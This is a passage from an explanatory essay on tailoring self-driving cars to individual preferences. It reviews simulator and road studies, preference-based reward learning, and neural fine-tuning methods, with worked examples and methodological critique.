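Haselberger and colleagues ran an experiment much like the 2017 one, but with better equipment. Their simulator moved, and the route copied a real German country road with more than 30 curves. They studied steering, so the car controlled its own speed even while participants steered by hand. The participants later rode in a passive style, a sporty style, a style that held the centre of the lane, and a replay of their own steering, which the researchers had secretly recorded.

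The 32 people who finished rated their satisfaction on a ten-point scale, averaging 8.3 for the passive style, 7.9 for the lane-centred one, 7.0 for the replay of their own driving and 5.7 for the sporty one. Only 18% clearly recognised their own replay, and 23% saw no resemblance. So the main pattern of the 2017 study also appears with twice as many people in a simulator whose motion passengers can feel, and the sporty style doesn't account for the replay's low rating.

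Caution may not be the whole explanation, though. A replay of a person's own driving contains every small steering correction they made in an unfamiliar machine, while a computer steered the other styles. People judged the lane-centred style more reliable than their own driving, even though it allowed harder cornering than the passive style and made no extra room for oncoming trucks. They may have disliked their unsteady steering as much as their driving style. This matters for IRL because a program that learns weights and then plans a smooth path would leave out most of those corrections.

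In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove a simulated highway by hand and then adjusted an automated car until they liked how it drove, rather than choosing from fixed styles. The automated driving they settled on was slower and smoother than their own, stayed closer to the middle of the lane and left longer gaps to the car ahead.

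The lower speeds and longer headways are useful evidence of preference, since participants could adjust how the car followed and overtook. The other two differences are weaker evidence. Participants had no control for lane position, and whatever settings they chose, an automatic controller normally holds the lane better than a person and doesn't make a person's small, unintended pedal movements.

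Shah and colleagues also report that automated preferences were often "inversely related" to manual driving, as if fast drivers wanted slow cars. They measured this using the cosine similarity between each person's two sets of standardised features, which was mostly negative. It could be negative because people generally wanted a more cautious car than they drove. Suppose two people drive at 120 and 130 km/h and want cars that go at 100 and 110 respectively. If the driven and preferred speeds are standardised together, each is compared with the average of all four, which is 115. Both people drive faster than that and want a car that goes slower, so they seem to want the opposite of how they drive, even though the faster driver wants the faster car.

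How much supervision a car requires may matter more to people than whether it drives like them. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation* (2018), drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though its lane changes were quite unlike their own, apparently because they didn't have to intervene. In *Investigating Users’ Preferences in Adaptive Driving Styles for Level 2 Driving Automation*, Sajednia, Akash and colleagues (2022) varied how a partly automated car, which the driver still has to watch, adapted its style. Trust, the traffic situation and the car's aggressiveness were among the main factors in which style people preferred and when they took over.

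A cautious car can also annoy people. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistance system that controls speed and never exceeds the legal limit. In a recording from a real road, one driver pressed the accelerator four times as the system slowed for two lower limits, and explained afterwards that it should have slowed later and more smoothly. Schwager and colleagues then built a version that learned from such corrections and tested it with 43 people in a moving simulator. Satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Everyone tried the learning version second, so some of the rise may come from practice. The test doesn't establish whether people want a car to drive the way they do, because the corrections show what they want from this system while it is driving.

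### On real roads

The best comparison outside a simulator produced two different results from the same people. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive half of a 71 km motorway route near Stuttgart as they normally would, and the other half, on the way back, as they would like an automated car to drive. On a scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), their normal driving averaged 0.38 and the style they demonstrated averaged 0.36, a difference that was not significant.

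Then they rode the route as passengers in a car that averaged 0.18. A safety driver supervised the car, and the researchers presented its ordinary assistance systems as more advanced than they were. Afterwards, 26 of the 42 named its driving style as one they would want, either by itself or along with other styles.

Going by their demonstrations, people want a car that drives as they do, but their choices after the ride suggest that most were content with a clearly more cautious one. The choices seem to me more informative for a carmaker, because people may not be able to demonstrate a kind of ride they have never had.

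They were also employees judging their own company's car, however, and it was the only automated style on offer.

The comfort ratings, however, suggest that people prefer a car that drives as they do. The 23 people whose own driving was close to the car's gave it an average of 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, and the 19 who drove more aggressively gave it 1.83. Safety ratings showed no such relation. Without a more aggressive car to compare, we can't tell whether the more aggressive drivers would have liked one better.

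*Holistic Vehicle Instrumentation for Assessing Driver Driving Styles* summarises an earlier experiment that used an equipped real car to imitate automated driving for assertive and defensive drivers. Overall, participants preferred the defensive style, though their preferences varied somewhat with how they drove themselves.

Only one of these studies put people in a car with nobody at the wheel. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took 30 people on their first robotaxi ride, about 40 minutes through Guangzhou, and asked them to think aloud and rate their trust every two minutes. When passengers' trust rose, they most often attributed it to cautious, smooth driving. Most comments on the car's conservative style were favourable, but one passenger wouldn't choose it when in a hurry, and another thought it was holding up the traffic behind.

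The rides took place outside rush hour and the passengers had no appointments to keep, so the study probably understates how much people mind a slow car. Wang and colleagues also didn't record how the passengers drive, so their results show that first-time riders like caution, but not that they want more of it than they show when driving.

### Why the two roles might differ

Basu and colleagues favour the explanation that passengers have less control than drivers. They cite Horswill and McKenna, who found that people prefer lower speeds when someone else is driving. A driver who gets too close to the car in front can brake as soon as she feels uneasy, but a passenger in an autonomous car has to hope that it has detected the problem.

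If people want a more cautious car because they don't yet trust it, the preference should fade as they get used to it. In Craig and Nojoumian's survey, people who already trusted self-driving cars showed no significant gap between their own driving style and the one they expected from the car, though this group was smaller than the whole sample, so the survey could have missed a modest gap. Vasile and colleagues found that average trust rose from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5 after a single ride. A car that sets its style from its owner's first week might therefore seem too cautious by the end of the year.

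Motion sickness wouldn't fade in the same way, and it would require a different change. Ten of the 42 people who began Haselberger and colleagues' experiment had to stop because of motion sickness. A passenger who feels sick needs gentler acceleration and cornering, so the weights on smoothness should rise. A larger gap to the car in front would help only if it reduced the braking. Forces on the body can't explain the 2017 result, because the students sat in a chair that didn't move.

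What a passenger can see matters too. The robotaxi riders had to sit in the back, which may have limited their view. One was impressed that the car's screen had shown a small motorcycle, and started looking at the screen again when the traffic got complicated. Another was uneasy when spray from a street-cleaning truck covered the view, but acknowledged that it made no difference to the car. Haselberger and colleagues' passive style moved aside for oncoming trucks, and was the only style in which meeting a truck didn't make people significantly less relaxed. Moving over may have reassured people partly because it showed that the car had detected the truck.

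Researchers could test whether poor visibility or unfamiliarity explains a passenger's wish for a slower car by giving her a clear view on one ride and a blocked view on another, or by repeating the rides after a month of use. If she still wanted a slower car after a month with a clear view, both explanations would be unlikely, and a carmaker would have better grounds for treating her wishes as a passenger as lasting preferences, distinct from those she has as a driver.

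## Asking the driver as well as watching

If a driver wants a gentler ride than she gives herself, watching her drive won't reveal it, but she may be able to tell us. She probably can't say how many points to deduct for each unit of sideways acceleration, so it is easier to show her two drives and ask which she prefers. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) developed a way to learn a reward function from such choices and tried it on driving.

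### Choosing between two drives

Suppose she sees trajectories A and B. Under the noisy-choice model, she picks A with probability

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R(B) - R(A)}}$$

If the rewards are equal, she picks A half the time, and if A's reward is two points higher, she picks it 88% of the time. These probabilities come from the earlier formula, applied to only two trajectories. The observer no longer has to guess which options she turned down, because both trajectories are on the screen.

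The driver on the 20-metre bend may want comfort or may simply like going at 5 m/s. If the observer asks whether she would rather take the bend at 5 or 8 m/s, she says "5" with probability 99.8% if she wants comfort and 99.7% if she likes 5 m/s, so the observer learns almost nothing from that answer. Even "8", which both kinds of driver would rarely say, is only 1.6 times as likely from a driver who likes 5 m/s as from one who wants comfort.

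The same question about the straight road is far more useful. A driver who wants comfort says "5" only 9% of the time, while one who likes 5 m/s still says it 99.7% of the time. If the observer initially thought the two motives equally likely, the answer "5" raises the probability that the driver likes 5 m/s to 92%, or odds of 11.5 to 1. The answer "8" gives odds of about 318 to 1 in favour of comfort.

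Watching her on a straight road would give much the same odds (13 to 1 and 286 to 1), but the observer would have to wait until she drove on one. Asking a question also lets the observer set the circumstances. If the clip shows an empty road on a warm day, neither a slow car in front nor a fear of ice should explain why she chose 5 m/s, provided she pictures the road the way the observer does.

### Which question to ask next

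A program can work out how useful a question is likely to be before asking it. It measures uncertainty in bits: a yes-or-no answer has one bit of uncertainty if both replies are equally likely, and none if the reply is certain. The expected information is

$$\text{uncertainty about the answer} - \text{average uncertainty if the motive were known}$$

For "5 or 8?" on the straight road, the observer expects her to say "5" 54% of the time, so the uncertainty about the answer is 0.99 bits. Even an observer who knew her motive would still have 0.23 bits of uncertainty on average, because her choices are noisy. Her answer therefore gives the observer about 0.77 bits of information about her motive on average. The table compares this question with some others.

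| Question | Picks the slower drive if she wants comfort | Picks the slower drive if she likes 5 m/s | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend, 5 or 8 m/s | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.0001 bits |
| Straight, 5 or 6.5 m/s | 19% | 81% | 0.30 bits |
| Straight, 6.5 or 8 m/s | 29% | 99% | 0.46 bits |
| Straight, 5 or 8 m/s | 9% | 99.7% | 0.77 bits |

Sadigh and colleagues used a different rule, called volume removal. Their program starts with every possible set of weights equally likely, and each answer lowers the probability of the weights that disagree with it. The program picks the question for which even the less helpful answer would remove as much probability as possible. In the dissertation *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) proves that choosing questions one at a time in this way removes at least 95% as much probability as the best possible plan would, given about three times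 as many questions. The guarantee holds only if we ignore the approximations in the program.

With the exact choice formula, volume removal amounts to picking the question whose answer is hardest to predict. On the straight road that would be "5 or 6.5?", since the two replies are almost equally likely, although it gives less than half the information of "5 or 8?". Two identical drives would score highest of all. (Sadigh's program used a simplified formula that avoids both mistakes here.)

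Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that volume removal often leads to questions people can't easily answer. In their example, a car's program has narrowed the owner's preferred merging speed only to between 20 and 30 mph. To split that range in half, the program could ask whether she prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but she couldn't tell the difference. Choosing questions by expected information avoids this, because the program learns very little from an answer that would be close to a coin toss whatever her preferences are.

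Bıyık and colleagues also have the program stop asking questions once the expected benefit of another one is smaller than the burden on the person. If our driver answers "8" on the straight road, no further question about these two motives can be expected to yield more than 0.03 bits. If she answers "5", asking again would in theory yield 0.33 bits, but she would probably just repeat herself, so the observer would do better to vary the question.

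### Ten questions per person

In Sadigh's driving simulator, each question showed two short drives past the same moving car. The program generated the whole situation, including both cars' starting positions and the other car's movements. The reward had five features: closeness to the edge of the road, staying in the lane, departure from the speed limit, alignment with the road, and closeness to the other car.

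Sadigh first tested the method on a simulated user with known weights and measured success by the cosine similarity between the true weights and the program's estimates. This score starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the proportions are exactly right, but an estimate can score high despite a large error. If the true weights are 1 and 1, an estimate of 1 and 0.5 scores 0.95, even though it makes one feature half as important as it should be. After 200 questions, the estimates were close to the true weights. The program also learned faster than two others, one that used random situations and one that chose from a fixed list of questions.

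Real people answered only ten questions each, and the program started from the same rough estimate for everyone. The participants then rated driving based on the weights the program had learned from their answers, and driving based on weights that Sadigh had altered slightly or a lot. They preferred the learned version, but most ended up with very similar weights. The experiment shows that people can teach a program to drive acceptably by answering questions, but not that the program can learn an individual's style.

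Sadigh blames the features and the simulator for the similarity. The common starting point may also have contributed, since ten answers can't move an estimate very far. Or perhaps the participants agreed about what good driving looked like in such a simple scene.

In a study with more questions, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), ten people each answered 150 questions about a simulated car after being told to aim for safe and efficient driving. About 70 answers were enough for the program to drive sensibly, and the researchers noticed a few differences between people in how the resulting cars drove. Even at ten seconds a question, 70 questions take nearly 12 minutes, longer than each driver spent demonstrating in the highway study.

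Adding features may also help. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) used a neural network to learn an extra feature from each person's answers and added it to the hand-written features. This predicted people's choices better and gave a different result for each person. But the extra feature has no name, so someone has to work out afterwards what the driver supposedly cares about.

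*Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) gets more information from each question by asking users about the drives' features as well as which drive they prefer. In a laboratory study of driving style, people preferred the car that learned from these fuller answers to one that learned from comparisons alone, and found it more pleasant to train. Each drive in a question was the best possible under some plausible reward, so users were in effect comparing whole sets of priorities. The researchers had already excluded rewards that encouraged crashes.

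### One drive, then ten questions

A comparison between two drives gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration records what the driver did at every moment. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues combine the two in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019). Their program uses a demonstration to find roughly the right weights, then refines them using the driver's answers to questions. Bıyık and colleagues later proved that this order is more efficient. A demonstration contains the same information whenever it arrives, but the program can choose questions about whatever is still uncertain.

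Palan and colleagues tested this in the same driving simulator with four features: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars. After one demonstration and ten questions, the program's weights were as accurate as after 30 questions alone. Two more demonstrations helped only during the first ten questions. The drivers were simulated, and each demonstration was the best drive a computer could find under the true weights, so the demonstrations were an unusually good starting point.

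They also tried keeping the demonstration as a third option in every question. If the person prefers one of the new drives, it replaces the demonstration in the next question. This helped most when the original demonstration was poor. In a separate test, asking people to rank three drives worked as well as asking them to pick the best of five. That makes sense, because there are six ways to rank three drives and only five ways to pick one from five.

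The study with real people used a robot arm instead of a car. Fifteen participants taught it to reach for a target while staying low and avoiding a block, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the arm did better with questions and said they would rather use that system again (p = .02 for both). Many found the arm hard to steer (one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot"), so their demonstrations were probably worse than most people's driving would be.

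Participants didn't rate the system with questions as easier to use. The program needed about 45 seconds to produce each question, or 11 minutes for all 15, and several people complained about the wait. One participant found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out.

The arm that learned only from demonstrations sometimes didn't reach for the target. It had put too much weight on avoiding the block. This did little harm in training but mattered in a test where the block was closer to the robot. A car that had learned about clearance only on wide roads might similarly fail to pass a parked van on a narrow one.

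Starting from a demonstration is risky when someone wants to be driven differently from how she drives. Suppose her driving favours a brisk style over a gentle one by 20 to 1, but each answer she gives as a passenger favours the gentle one by 3 to 1. After two answers the odds still favour the brisk style, by 20 to 9, and only after a third do they favour the gentle one, by 27 to 20. Bıyık and colleagues' model lets the designer treat demonstrations as less reliable than answers, so that fewer answers are needed to overrule them, but someone has to decide how much less reliable they are.

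The starting point can also come from other people. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) describes a program that turns recorded laps of a handling track into practice comparisons before it asks its user anything. The researchers had told skilled drivers to drive the laps comfortably or quickly. The program generated 243 comparisons from four driving styles, and a fifth style stood in for the new user.

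### When a driver forgets to show something

All these questions are about drives the program made up. A program could instead tell the driver what it is unsure about and ask her to demonstrate it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) developed a method for this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* and tested it on a robot arm carrying a coffee cup and on a small grid. They didn't test it on driving, though the problem they address is common there.

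The problem is that people don't attend to everything at once. Merker and colleagues therefore give each feature its own level of attention, a, next to its weight, w:

$$P(\text{trajectory}) \propto e^{a_1 w_1 f_1 + a_2 w_2 f_2 + \dots + a_n w_n f_n}$$

If a driver pays no attention to a feature, its weight has no effect on what she does, so the recording contains no evidence of it. The patient driver at the parked van gave closeness a weight of −4 and waited 73% of the time. If she were busy talking and paid no attention to closeness, only the delay would count, and she would wait 27% of the time. A driver who didn't care about closeness but minded delay just as much would also wait 27% of the time.

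Merker and colleagues' method goes as follows:

1. Measure how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Someone who is trying to control a feature tends to keep it steady.
2. Compare this variation with that of simulated demonstrators who did or didn't attend to the feature, and find the features that the person most likely neglected. A language model first removes features that most people would consider irrelevant to the task.
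3. Name the neglected features to the person and ask for new demonstrations that focus on them.
4. Fit the weights to both sets of demonstrations, assuming low attention to the named features in the first set and high attention to them in the second. For the other features, assume the reverse.

In the van example, the program would report uncertainty about distance to parked vehicles. If the patient driver then paid attention to clearance but still minded the delay, she would go back to waiting 73% of the time. The indifferent driver would wait no more often than before.

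When a simulated person gave ten ordinary demonstrations and up to five extra ones, the method generally learned better rewards than asking about random features did. Merker and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a real arm by hand. Before the extra demonstrations, the arm either gave no guidance, performed the task using the reward it had learned so far, or named the neglected feature. On a scale where the gap between the worst and best test trajectories is 1, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the arm named the feature, but worsened by 0.018 when it gave no guidance and by 0.016 when it performed the task.

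The improvement was small and depended on the fourth step. When the program treated all the demonstrations alike, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. When it applied the special weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The main benefit may therefore have come from the program having information about what people were attending to, rather than from much better demonstrations. That information is still useful, and the program gets it only by telling people where to focus.

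Naming a feature didn't significantly reduce reported workload. Five people preferred it, five preferred to see the arm's attempt first, and two preferred no guidance. People could also misunderstand what the arm was asking for. When it said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants moved the arm as far away as they could, and others brought it closer to show a safe working distance. A driver whose car asked about its distance from parked vans might react either way.

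The experiment with 12 people also left out two things a car would need to do. The arm always named the right feature, so the experiment didn't test whether the program could detect neglect. The researchers had also told the participants that all four features mattered, so no participant was indifferent to any of them. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations.

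Detecting neglect could be harder in traffic. A driver stuck behind a bus at 40 km/h drives at a very steady speed, so this test could wrongly indicate that she is paying careful attention to it. Her clearance might vary widely only because some streets are narrower than others. For a fair comparison, the simulated demonstrators would need to drive the same roads in the same traffic.

### What a clip leaves out

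People may also judge a clip differently from a ride, because nothing pushes them sideways while they watch a screen. Suppose the driver who wants comfort minds sideways acceleration only a quarter as much on screen as in a car. On the 20-metre bend, she would choose 8 m/s over 5 m/s about 55% of the time on screen, but in the car she would choose 5 m/s more than 99% of the time. A program that relied on her on-screen answers would take the bend too fast for her, even if its questions were reasonable and she answered honestly.

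Researchers still often use clips. In *Drive My Way* (2026), evaluators watched short clips of a car instructed to drive in a conservative, neutral or aggressive style, and judged whether its behaviour matched. This is a fair test of whether a style is recognisable, but people can recognise aggressive driving without knowing how they would feel riding in the car. Schwager and colleagues argue for collecting feedback on real roads while the assistance system is driving. Drivers' corrections are then based on a ride they are experiencing, but cover only the situations that come up.

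Researchers are tempted to do without people because answering questions takes effort. *STAGE* learns its style scale from comparisons between pairs of drives, but it uses a set of rules to make those comparisons because this takes less effort than asking people. When another car is within 20 metres, for instance, the rules count a smaller distance as more aggressive. This may be a sensible way to sort drives by style, but the answers reflect the researchers' idea of aggression and contain no evidence about what any particular passenger wants.

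Demonstrations are still the easier way to learn most of what a person's driving can reveal. Settling four weights, each to one of 100 possible values, would take at least 27 comparisons even if every answer gave a full bit of information, and real answers give less. Ordinary driving supplies thousands of small decisions about timing, speed and steering without interrupting the driver, and she feels the consequences of each one. Researchers can then use questions to learn what her driving leaves out, including how she wants to be driven and what she wants in situations she may never meet while being recorded, such as a choice between two bad outcomes.

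## Neural driving models matched to one person's style

A reward function with a few named weights can capture only a small part of how someone ordinarily drives. Some self-driving systems instead use a large neural network that turns camera images into a planned trajectory. In 2026, several research groups tried to make such networks drive like particular people.

### From camera images to a trajectory

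The network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a program feeds it images from a recorded drive, compares the positions it predicts for the next few seconds with those the driver reached, and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. This is the copying that Kieto tested, which researchers call *behaviour cloning*. Once the network can drive, the program can continue training it on one person's recordings, which is called *fine-tuning*. Fine-tuning often changes only part of the network so that the car keeps its general ability to drive.

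When an IRL program fits seven weights to a driver, an engineer can read each one. The network in *Drive My Way* combines a vision part with about 300 million parameters and a language part with about 500 million, and none of these parameters is the weight on a single feature such as jerk. However, the network can learn habits that nobody thought to list as features, perhaps slowing down near a school.

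The disadvantage shows up on new roads. An engineer who fitted the comfort reward to slow turns on the 20-metre bend would expect the driver to speed up on a straight road, and one who fitted a preference for 5 m/s wouldn't. Only one of them would be right, but both could make their prediction without running a model. An engineer who fine-tuned a network on the same turns would have to run it on a straight road to find out what it does.

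### Fifty people on four short routes

For *Driving with A Thousand Faces*, later renamed *Driving Like Yourself*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 50 people in a driving simulator with a gaming wheel and pedals. Each person drove two routes of about a kilometre eight times each and two others twice each, which took a little over an hour in all. The drivers were 19 to 27 years old and had been driving for two and a half years on average. The researchers are publishing the recordings, sorted by driver, as *Person2Drive*. Because everyone repeated the same routes, the recordings show how much each person's driving varies between runs. The Highway 101 recordings could not show this because they covered only a minute of each commuter's driving.

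To describe a style, Dong and colleagues started with a long list of candidate measurements and kept the ten that differed most between drivers. The candidates included forward acceleration, overtakes per kilometre and time to collision, which is the distance to another car divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The researchers also rescaled each measurement separately for each kind of scene. This is a sensible way to tell drivers apart, but it doesn't identify what they care about. If all 50 drivers were equally careful to leave room for cyclists, the method would leave out the distance they kept from cyclists, because it wouldn't vary between drivers.

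The style score compares two sets of drives. It first gives every pair of drives a closeness, which is 1 if their ten numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It then averages the closeness over all pairs within each set and between the sets, and combines the averages into a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \text{closeness within set 1} + \text{closeness within set 2} - 2 \times \text{closeness between the sets}$$

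$$\text{style score} = \frac{1}{1 + \text{MMD}}$$

In this invented example, the only measurement is acceleration, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the closeness of two drives that differ by d is e^(−2d²). One driver's two drives have accelerations of 0.2 and 0.3, and another driver's have 0.8 and 0.9. The average closeness is 0.99 within each driver's set and 0.49 between the sets, so the MMD is 1.0 and the style score is 0.50. If we instead compare the first driver's drives with two more of her own, at 0.25 and 0.35, the style score is 0.91.

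With a closeness that runs from 0 to 1, the squared MMD can't exceed 2, so the score can't fall below about 0.41, although Dong and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

### About as similar as a stranger

Dong and colleagues adapt the network in three stages:

1. Train a general driving network. It proposes 20 trajectories at a time, each with a confidence score, and the car follows the one with the highest.
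2. Train a second, much smaller network to estimate the ten style numbers from a trajectory and a bird's-eye view of the scene.
3. Fine-tune the last part of the driving network on one person's recordings, so that all 20 proposals have style numbers close to those of what the person really did.

The small network, which they call a reward model, estimates how abrupt or how close a trajectory is. It doesn't rank one trajectory above another, so it isn't a reward function in the sense used so far. If the driver was crawling behind a bus, the third stage trains the car to crawl too.

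| Comparison | Style score |
|---|---|
| A driver's drives with each other | 0.941 |
| Two different drivers | 0.681 |
| A driver and the network before fine-tuning | 0.665 |
| A driver and the network after ordinary fine-tuning | 0.676 |
| A driver and the network after the full method | 0.680 |

The method made the car drive more like its driver. The score rose for 84% of drivers on one route and 76% on the other, and the improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). But the gain was only about 5% of the gap between 0.665 and 0.941, and nearly three quarters of it came from ordinary fine-tuning. If the rows are comparable, the personalised car resembled its driver about as much as a random other participant did.

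In a separate comparison, behaviour cloning scored 0.681, IRL 0.659, preference learning 0.680 and the researchers' own method 0.706, which would cover about 15% of the distance. The ranking isn't secure, because the main results give the researchers' method 0.680, which ties with preference learning and falls just behind behaviour cloning. Their method also had an advantage, because its third stage trains the car on the same ten numbers that the score measures. IRL's low score shows that it was worse at reproducing those numbers here, but nobody measured how well it found out what drivers wanted.

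Part of the trouble is that the underlying network doesn't drive very well. On Bench2Drive, a set of difficult simulated situations, it succeeded only 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 15% after. To get it round the routes, Dong and colleagues gave it more frequent guidance about where to go and added a rule that brakes whenever the car in front is less than 6 metres away or less than 1.5 seconds from a collision. This rule prevents the car from copying a driver who habitually stops 4 metres behind the next car at a red light. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that these measures suppress individual style, and a more capable network might well score higher.

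The drivers' own style also changed with the road. When Dong and colleagues compared the same people's drives on two different routes, the score averaged 0.66, slightly lower than for two different people. The average top speed was 121 km/h on one route and 83 km/h on another, and people braked about four times on the first and 16 on the second. Most of this is probably due to what the roads allowed rather than any change in taste. But matching someone's ten numbers on one route gives little indication of what her numbers should be on another.

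### What 50 people were choosing between

Dong and colleagues also had 50 people choose between drives. The participants picked the personalised drive 76% of the time on one route and 72% on the other. If each person chose once per route between two drives, 38 people picked the personalised drive on the first route and 36 on the second, far more than the 25 we would expect from guessing.

Dong and colleagues don't report what they asked participants or whose style each person saw, so the participants' choices are hard to interpret. If the question was which drive was more like the person's own, the result is good evidence of likeness and would suggest that people notice similarities the style score doesn't capture. If the question was which drive was more comfortable, the result would be evidence about preference, though from people watching a simulated drive. If participants saw a stranger's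 style, they could judge how well it matched a recording, but their answers wouldn't show whether people like being driven in their own style.

They may also have preferred the personalised drive because the car drove more safely or competently, whether or not it matched their style. Fine-tuning raised the network's general driving score on these routes from 58 to 70, although the network completed very slightly fewer of them.

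A clearer test would show each person three drives: one fitted to her, one fitted to another participant and one from the original network. If she chose the drive fitted to her over the one fitted to the other participant, general competence couldn't explain her choice. The researchers would also need to ask separately which drive was most like her own driving and which she would want to ride in, since people often want a car to drive more cautiously than they do.

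### A profile and an instruction

*Drive My Way* separates a driver's lasting habits from what they want on a particular trip. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving, then drove through 20 simulated situations, such as overtaking, merging and meeting pedestrians.

For the lasting habits, one network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers and a second turns a stretch of driving into a list of the same length. Training makes the two lists more similar if they come from the same person and less similar if they don't. The formula resembles the noisy-choice model, with people as the options. Suppose a stretch of driving has a similarity of 0.9 to the driver's own questionnaire and 0.1 to each of two other drivers' questionnaires. Dividing the similarities by 0.2 and taking exponentials gives 90, 1.6 and 1.6, so the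 program gives the right person a 96% probability.

*Drive My Way* calls the result a long-term preference, but the training rewards whatever identifies a driver. If one of the 30 drivers nervously taps the brake before every junction, the tapping is a strong clue to her identity, even though she might prefer a car that didn't do it. Also, when the car drives, the only information it gets about the driver is the numbers from the questionnaire, so it predicts how she drives from what she wrote about herself.

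The program then fine-tunes the driving network to imitate each driver. It also pairs each driver with the least similar other driver and scales the recorded actions to create artificial examples of the contrast between them. The resulting cars therefore drive differently from one another partly because the researchers trained them to differ.

To test the match, the researchers sorted the drivers into clusters from their recordings and checked whether the car's driving fell into the right person's cluster. It did on 85% of test routes, averaged over the ten drivers with published results, and on 83% for two people who had not been in the training data. That is promising for new customers, but the test doesn't distinguish between drivers in the same cluster. If 30 drivers fell into three clusters of ten, a car meant to match one driver would pass if it drove like any of the other nine in that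 cluster.

Ten evaluators also compared the car's drives with the drivers' recordings and rated their similarity between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10 for four drivers. A program controlled by two preference weights, for speed and comfort, scored between 3.5 and 6.2. This suggests that two such weights are too few to reproduce a style, although the two programs also used different driving networks. The ratings measure only similarity, since nobody asked the drivers whether they would like the ride.

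### Who decides what "aggressive" means

For a particular trip, the user can add an instruction in ordinary language, such as "I'm late for work". This part of *Drive My Way* goes back to a weighted sum:

$$R = w_s \times \text{safety} + w_e \times \text{efficiency} + w_c \times \text{comfort}$$

Safety is 1 if the time to collision stays above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Comfort is 1 if steering and acceleration stay within limits and 0 otherwise. Efficiency is highest at a preferred speed and falls off on either side of it. During training, a large language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene and proposes the three weights, the threshold, the preferred speed and the limits. Experts then check these values.

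The designers had already made most of the important decisions. They labelled every training instruction conservative, neutral or aggressive, and set upper bounds on the values for each style. "Aggressive" meant a higher preferred speed, more weight on efficiency and a smaller safety margin. Someone who is late for work might want the car to take shorter gaps at junctions but still go gently round bends because she is holding a coffee. Someone else might want the reverse. If both gave the same instruction, the program would treat them the same way, and neither person's driving would have influenced the weights.

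The table compares fixed weights with weights that depend on the instruction. Even with fixed weights, the safety threshold and comfort limits still varied.

| Weights | Instruction | Average speed | Gap to the car in front | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Aggressive | 7.86 m/s | 26.5 m | 71.0% |
| Fixed | Conservative | 7.75 m/s | 26.9 m | 71.1% |
| Set by the instruction | Aggressive | 7.72 m/s | 26.4 m | 67.4% |
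| Set by the instruction | Conservative | 6.18 m/s | 30.1 m | 71.6% |

Changing the weights clearly made the car respond to instructions. But nearly all the difference in speed and gap came from the conservative car slowing down and dropping back. The aggressive car accelerated harder than before without going faster on average, and it failed more often.

An instruction shifts a person's style without replacing it. In situations that might need sudden braking, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed from 8.1 to 9.6 m/s with one driver's profile and from 4.6 to 5.0 m/s with another's. Even with the aggressive instruction, the car drove much slower with the second profile than it normally did with the first. That seems right, though the researchers didn't check it by having the drivers hurry.

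### One number for a whole style

*STAGE* describes phrases like "drive a bit faster" as too vague, so its users set a single style number with a slider from −1 to +1. The same network can also work in reverse, assigning a value on this scale to each moment of a recorded drive.

The slider's meaning depends on the scoring rule that replaces people's comparisons. The rule treats closeness to other cars, speed and throttle as signs of aggression, along with distance from the lane line when another vehicle is near. Lane distance is meant to capture overtaking, but it would also apply to the woman who passes a parked van with two metres to spare. She has to move further out of her lane than someone who squeezes by, so this part of the rule counts her consideration as aggression. On a real road, a car climbing a hill would also seem more aggressive because it needs more throttle.

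A single scale can also give two very different styles the same value. Suppose the score is speed in m/s divided by 10, plus 10 divided by the gap in metres if the gap is under 20 metres. A driver who goes at 20 m/s and stays 40 metres back, a headway of two seconds, scores 2. A driver who goes at 10 m/s and stays 10 metres back, a headway of one second, scores 1 + 1, which is also 2. A passenger who wants a fast car that keeps its distance can't select that combination with the slider. If she moves it down to get more room, she may get less speed as well.

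The researchers also warn that the same value can feel different in different places. One setting might produce full acceleration from a standstill but a slow turn at a junction, so the user may have to keep adjusting it. They say the method could learn several scales at once, but would need more data.

The slider worked fairly well as a control, though. In 20 randomly generated simulated scenes, the car safely completed 92% of the distance on average, compared with 79% for a similar network that offered three separate styles. The recordings are weaker as evidence about people's habits. The researchers had asked the drivers to vary their style, so the recordings show what those drivers thought cautious and aggressive driving looked like.

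### Letting people choose a profile

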